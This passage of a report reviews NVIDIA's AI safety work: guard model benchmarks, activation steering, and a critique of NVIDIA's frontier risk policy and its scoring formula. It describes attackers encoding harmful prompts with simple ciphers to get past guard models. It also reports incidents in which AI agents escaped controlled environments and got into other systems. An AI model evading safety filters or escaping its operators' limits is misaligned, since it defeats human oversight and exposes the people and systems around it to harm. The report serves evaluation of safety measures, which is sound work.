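Long reasoning adds delay to ordinary moderation without improving it. The model trained to work both with and without reasoning does slightly better with reasoning switched off, which adds no delay. Full reasoning is more useful for custom policies, where a model has to set aside what it learned about harm and apply the rule it is given. Adding topic-following data also helped with custom policies, raising a model with full reasoning from 87.1% to 89.3%. The times are averages for large batches on eight powerful chips, so a single message would take longer.

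The paper also reports that reasoning models need much less training data. A model trained on 5,000 examples scored as well as one trained on the full set of about 87,000. With only 500 examples, a model scored about 75% on the usual training schedule and 82.8% when the team went through the examples 50 times. This is useful for a company with few labelled examples, but it is weaker evidence that reasoning is the cause, because the main results include no model without reasoning trained on the same small samples. Such a model might also have levelled off at 5,000.

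### Changing the model's internal activity

Parisien has also worked on controls inside the LLM. *SafeSteer* (Ghosh, Ziser and colleagues, 2025) changes the activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers as it writes. One example in the paper is a character in a crime game who should talk about crime without giving dangerous advice. A guard model could block the player's message, but a flat refusal would spoil the game.

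The method first records the LLM's activations on harmful and safe texts. For each category of harm, it subtracts the average activations for harmful texts from the average for safe texts. The result is a "steering vector" that points from harmful towards safe. While the LLM writes, the software adds a multiple of this vector to the activations at one layer. The method doesn't require retraining, but the developer must have access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial LLMs.

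In one example, an unsteered model is asked for the easiest way to win a fight and answers, "Kill your opponent." The steered version recommends fighting fair and keeping calm. With the best settings, steering cut Llama 3 8B's unsafe replies to zero in three categories, from rates between 80% and 92.5%. With Llama 2 7B, unsafe replies about adult content fell only from 70% to 60%. Steering also sometimes lowered the quality of replies. In one version of the experiment, the coherence of Llama 3's replies about hate and violence fell from 3.0 to 1.9 on a scale that normally runs to 4. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the method isn't good enough to be a system's only safety filter.

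### How the guard models do on other people's tests

The best independent test of NVIDIA's guard models comes from researchers at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology and Aramco, the Saudi oil company. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, compared 18 guard models on 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, together with the reasoning and final replies of four LLMs. NVIDIA's entry was an 8-billion-parameter successor to the Aegis models, trained on about 515,000 samples, 15 times as many as *AEGIS2.0* contains. These are some of the F1 scores, with a separate column for prompts that attackers had disguised with a simple code such as a Caesar cipher:

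| Guard model | Prompts | LLM's reasoning | Final replies | Encoded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard 8B | 91% | 83% | 84% | 5% |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 88% | 84% | 86% | 48% |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron guard 8B | 86% | 78% | 81% | 29% |
| WildGuard 7B | 86% | 60% | 70% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 73% | 63% | 66% | 55% |

NVIDIA's model generalises fairly well. It was well above average on prompts, reasoning and replies, though it ranked eighth on prompts and ninth on replies. It held up better than WildGuard on the LLMs' reasoning, a kind of text that most guard models were not trained on. The comparison may favour the top model, YuFeng-XGuard, because several of the people who built it also helped create S-Eval, the dataset that supplied the harmful prompts.

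The encoded prompts are a more serious problem, and not only for NVIDIA. A guard model that recognizes a harmful request in plain English may miss the same request when the user shifts every letter by three places. If the LLM behind the guard can decode the message, the attacker gets through.

NVIDIA's model was also poor at identifying the type of harm, with an F1 of 27%, compared with 62% for OpenAI's open guard model. *AEGIS2.0* had reported up to 94% accuracy on this task, but on different data and after grouping similar categories. This matters because Ghosh and colleagues had argued that a company needs to know the category to tell users why it blocked them.

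Wu and colleagues found that NVIDIA's model missed harmful content considerably more often than it blocked safe content. Judging by its F1 scores, the model missed roughly 15% to 25% of the harmful prompts and 18% to 32% of the harmful replies.

Even the leading models would raise many false alarms in ordinary use, where harmful messages are rare. PolyGuard missed 9.6% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 9.1% of safe ones. At those rates, a company that received a million messages, 1,000 of them harmful, would catch about 900 of the harmful ones and block about 91,000 safe ones. Everyday messages may be easier to judge than the safe ones in the test, but in this example the false-alarm rate would have to fall about a hundredfold before most alarms were correct.

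A second comparison produced similar results for NVIDIA's models. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports average F1 scores on text prompts of 79.5% for the 8B model and 80.0% for a newer NVIDIA reasoning model half its size. The best score was 84.3%, from Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. On replies, the NVIDIA models scored 72.9% and 71.1%, and the best score was 78.8%. This is weaker evidence than *TRACE* because Zhu and colleagues were promoting a rival model. They had also trained that model partly on Aegis 2.0, which was one of the tests.

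Rankings of guard models differ between studies partly because each study uses its own tests and definition of harm. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison run in partnership with NVIDIA, notes that there is still no common standard for evaluating guard models.

Guard models also now compete with "decision models", which classify text quickly and cheaply for many purposes. Several companies, including OpenAI and Cloudflare, released such models in the autumn of 2026. In *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, Saha (2026) warns developers against accepting the default cut-off of 0.50 between yes and no, because another value may suit their task much better. Choosing a cut-off is much like choosing between the defensive and permissive versions of Aegis, but it does not require training a second model.

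## Grading and reducing the risks of more capable models

*Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (2025), by Barnaby Simkin, Nikki Pope, Leon Derczynski and Christopher Parisien, is the broadest statement on AI risk that carries Parisien's name. It describes how NVIDIA decides how dangerous a new model is, who may approve its release, and how to reduce its risks. The four write as "we" on the company's behalf, so the paper is better evidence of NVIDIA's policy than of Parisien's personal opinions. The policy existed by March 2025, when METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, listed it among those of twelve companies. The August 2025 edition appears to be the latest.

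### Five levels of risk

NVIDIA grades each model by its intended use, its capabilities and its autonomy. The highest of the three grades becomes the model's overall level, which determines how much oversight it needs:

| Level | Intended use | Capabilities | Autonomy | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retail, entertainment, no particular industry | Object detection, translation | Only responds to requests | Engineers document test results |
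| 2 | Manufacturing, finance, education, farming | Text generation, speech synthesis | Deterministic agent | Same as level 1 |
| 3 | Healthcare, transport, robotics, politics | Molecule discovery, image manipulation | Non-deterministic agent | Engineers also document safeguards, with periodic reviews |
| 4 | Defence and security | Biometric identification, many distinct capabilities | Autonomous agent with human oversight | Detailed assessment, approved by the head of the business unit |
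| 5 | None listed | Many undefined capabilities | Autonomous agent that acts without the user's approval | Detailed assessment, approved by an independent committee, such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee |

Suppose NVIDIA built a chatbot to answer an airline's customers. It would get a 3 for transport, a 2 for generating text and a 1 for autonomy, so its overall level would be 3. If the chatbot could also rebook passengers without asking them, its level would be 5. Level 5 is strict for a system whose worst mistake might be putting someone on the wrong plane, but it makes a committee look at agents before they act alone.

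Some laws grade risk by computing power instead. California's SB 53 singles out developers who use an extraordinarily high amount of it, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Parisien and his co-authors believe their three criteria are a better proxy for risk, though they admit that such a simple scheme has reliability problems. Their best argument is that computing power doesn't separate harmless uses from dangerous ones. Object detection software that counts stock in a shop is fairly harmless, but the same kind of software could hurt a patient if it misses a surgical instrument.

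A computing-power threshold is a number, so it is hard to dispute. Under NVIDIA's scheme, someone has to judge whether a model has many "distinct" capabilities, which is level 4, or many "undefined" ones, which is level 5. NVIDIA also has a commercial reason to dislike laws based on computing power, because it sells the chips that provide it, but that doesn't make its argument wrong. Governments can use a threshold to identify the few developers they should watch, while a company can use NVIDIA's levels to decide which of its many products to examine.

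Ordinary safeguards can't lower a model's level. The software a self-driving car uses to perceive the road, for example, stays at level 3 even if it works perfectly. But restricting how a model is used can lower its level. NVIDIA would lower a level 5 model to level 4 by testing it under well-defined conditions, then using technical means to prevent anyone from using it outside them.

This makes sense if the restriction holds. But if it depended on a topic-following model like the ones in the previous section, some off-topic requests would get through. The drop to level 4 also moves the final decision from an independent committee to the head of a business unit, who probably wants to release the product.

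### Scoring a hazard before and after controls

The detailed assessment scores each hazard from 1 to 64:

Risk = likelihood × severity × observability

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 (very low probability) to 4 (high probability). Each of the other four ratings is 0.5, 1 or 2. For example, a permanent hazard gets 2 for duration and a temporary one gets 0.5. A high "observability" score means the hazard is hard to detect or predict, despite the name.

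Simkin and colleagues illustrate the method with a model that hostile prompts could induce to write disinformation. They score this hazard at 49 before controls and 5 afterwards, but they don't give the ratings behind either number. The formula can't produce 49. A hazard scores 64 only if every rating is at its maximum, and lowering any one rating by a single step gives exactly 48. If the starting score should have been 48, these ratings would fit the example:

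| Rating | Before | After | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 4 | 1 | Block toxic prompts |
| Duration | 2 | 2 | None |
| Speed of onset | 2 | 0.5 | Limit the rate of requests |
| Detectability | 2 | 1 | Add an invisible watermark |
| Predictability | 1 | 1 | None |
| Risk score | 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 | 1 × 2.5 × 2 = 5 | |

The example is only a template, so the mistake may have had no practical effect. A bigger worry is that the result depends so heavily on the prompt filter, which has to cut the frequency from the highest rating to the lowest. If the filter cut it only from 4 to 3, the final score would be 15. "High" and "very low" probability have no numerical definitions, so it's unclear what a filter would have to achieve. Suppose it misses 20% of toxic prompts, which is within the range estimated above for NVIDIA's own guard model. If attempts are independent, someone who tries ten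 toxic prompts has an 89% chance of getting at least one through.

A more basic flaw is that the formula's "severity" covers how long a hazard lasts and how quickly it begins, but not how many people it hurts or how badly. An AI-assisted pandemic with a very low probability could score at most 1 × 4 × 4 = 16. A shop's chatbot that often gives the wrong opening hours could score 4 × 3 × 2 = 24, if the errors are intermittent, immediate, evenly spread and hard to detect. The authors concede that the exact score of a single risk means little, and they value the method for comparing risks, but here the formula wrongly ranks the chatbot's errors above the pandemic.

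### Four hazards and layers of guardrails

Parisien and his co-authors name four hazards that frontier models may present:

- cyber offence, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- persuasion and manipulation, including disinformation
- discrimination at scale

They propose looking for these with public benchmarks, with experts who attack the model, and with Garak, NVIDIA's open-source scanner for weaknesses in LLMs. One of the benchmarks, WMDP, tests for knowledge that could help someone build weapons. Others are a poor fit. GLUE appears in their list as a test of whether a model produces misleading content, but it measures general language understanding. They acknowledge that few benchmarks target frontier risks and that developers may have to adapt existing ones.

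The four hazards do not include loss of human control over an AI system. The policy partly addresses this risk by raising a model's level for autonomy and by suggesting controls such as keeping a human in the loop and preventing a model from setting its own sub-goals. But it gives no reason for the omission and includes no test for a model that resists or evades its operators.

The policy presents NeMo Guardrails as a way to make hazards less frequent, with rails at several points in an application. According to the policy, such layers ensure that "if one layer is compromised, others remain effective". That claim is too strong. If two checks each miss 20% of harmful prompts, only 4% get past both when their mistakes are unrelated, but up to 20% do when the same tricks fool both.

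These layers also depend on who runs the model. The authors accept that there are fewer opportunities to reduce risk once people can download a model, and NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026) describes its Nemotron models as open-weight, which means people can download them. Anyone who runs their own copy can leave out the prompt filter and the rate limit. In the disinformation example, the score would then fall only from 48 to 32, and only if the watermark survived. The policy's last resort is to withdraw or delete a dangerous model, but NVIDIA can't delete other people's copies.

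### Flexible oversight or fixed limits

NVIDIA lets its engineering teams choose their own controls and increases oversight with the level of risk. Simkin and colleagues argue that the company makes too many kinds of models for one rigid set of rules. They mention "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" but don't say what would make a pause necessary.

A company could instead state in advance which test results would make it stop. Outsiders could then check whether it kept its word, and managers would find it harder to rationalize a release. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones and restore the pause commitments it weakened. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* argues that AI companies' policies fall short of risk assessment in mature fields, even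 though those fields' worst accidents are far smaller than human extinction and their systems can't subvert their own assessment.

Fixed limits also have drawbacks. A company may set them badly before it understands the risk, and a company that stops when others don't may fall behind less careful competitors.

The flexible approach seems right for most of NVIDIA's products, such as translation software, which doesn't need a halting condition. The case for fixed limits is much stronger at level 5, where a mistake could be catastrophic and, with a downloadable model, impossible to undo. NVIDIA could add such a limit without abandoning its system. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it could set a maximum for the score that remains after controls. It would first have to correct the formula, because a maximum would be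 of little use if an unlikely pandemic could score below it.

### How outside reviewers scored the policy

In a review for the organisation SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues compared the published policies of twelve companies. They used 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each from 0% to 100%. NVIDIA got 16% overall. The median was 18%, and the scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

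NVIDIA did best on governance, where it scored 23%, slightly above the median. It had the highest score of all twelve companies for risk culture because of its plans for staff training, safety drills and interviews with engineers. Its weakest area was risk analysis, at 11%. The reviewers found no stated limit on acceptable risk, no audits and no defined trigger for a pause. They also criticised NVIDIA for omitting loss of control, though the whole industry is weak there. NVIDIA scored 7% for measures against it, and the median company scored 6%.

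The two-point gap between NVIDIA and the median means little. The reviewers scored only companies' written policies, so a careful company with a vague policy would score badly, and many scores were judgement calls. Their summary lists a "robust risk modeling methodology" among NVIDIA's strengths and a lack of risk modelling among its weaknesses. They also gave NVIDIA credit for "extreme isolation of weight storage", a phrase that isn't in the August 2025 edition and may come from an earlier one. SaferAI had helped to write the policy of G42, which came third. The specific gaps are more informative than the total score, and anyone can check them against NVIDIA's text.

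METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) uses a simpler method, recording which of nine elements each of the twelve policies contains. NVIDIA's has five: protection of model weights, safeguards on deployment, conditions for halting development, accountability and a process for updates. It lacks capability thresholds, conditions for halting deployment, a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities in testing, and a testing schedule. METR is generous in counting the conditions for halting development, because a promise to pause "when necessary" hardly sets a condition. Stelling and colleagues more reasonably gave it 25%.

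### Is NVIDIA developing frontier models?

Parisien and his co-authors wrote in 2025 that NVIDIA was not developing frontier models. They defined these as general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of undefined tasks and are more capable than the most advanced existing models.

The company has since become more ambitious. NVIDIA (2026) announced in March that it would work with Mistral AI, Thinking Machines Lab and others on open, "frontier-level" models. Nemotron 3 Ultra, an LLM with 550 billion parameters, followed in June. NVIDIA (2026) calls it "frontier-scale" and says it developed the model from December 2025 to April 2026.

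This doesn't contradict the 2025 statement, because even Nemotron 3 Ultra doesn't meet the definition of a frontier model. According to *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, independent testing ranked it first among open-weight models from US developers but behind the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. But under this definition, a company that always stayed slightly behind the leader would never develop a frontier model, however dangerous its models became. NVIDIA's own levels are a better test, because a model reaches level 5 if it has a wide variety of undefined capabilities, whether or not a competitor has a stronger model. A general-purpose LLM the size of Nemotron 3 Ultra seems to qualify.

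NVIDIA's newest safety product deals with agents that escape their operators' limits, a risk close to the one missing from the company's list of hazards. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Nvidia Launches Open-Source Platform Aimed at Keeping AI Agents From Hacking* that NVIDIA launched it in September 2026 after a series of incidents in which agents escaped controlled environments and got into other systems. TechSpot's *Nvidia launches safety platform to stop AI agents going rogue* (2026) describes its two parts as OpenShell, open-source software that keeps agents within set boundaries, and Sentry, a watchdog that runs on separate hardware.
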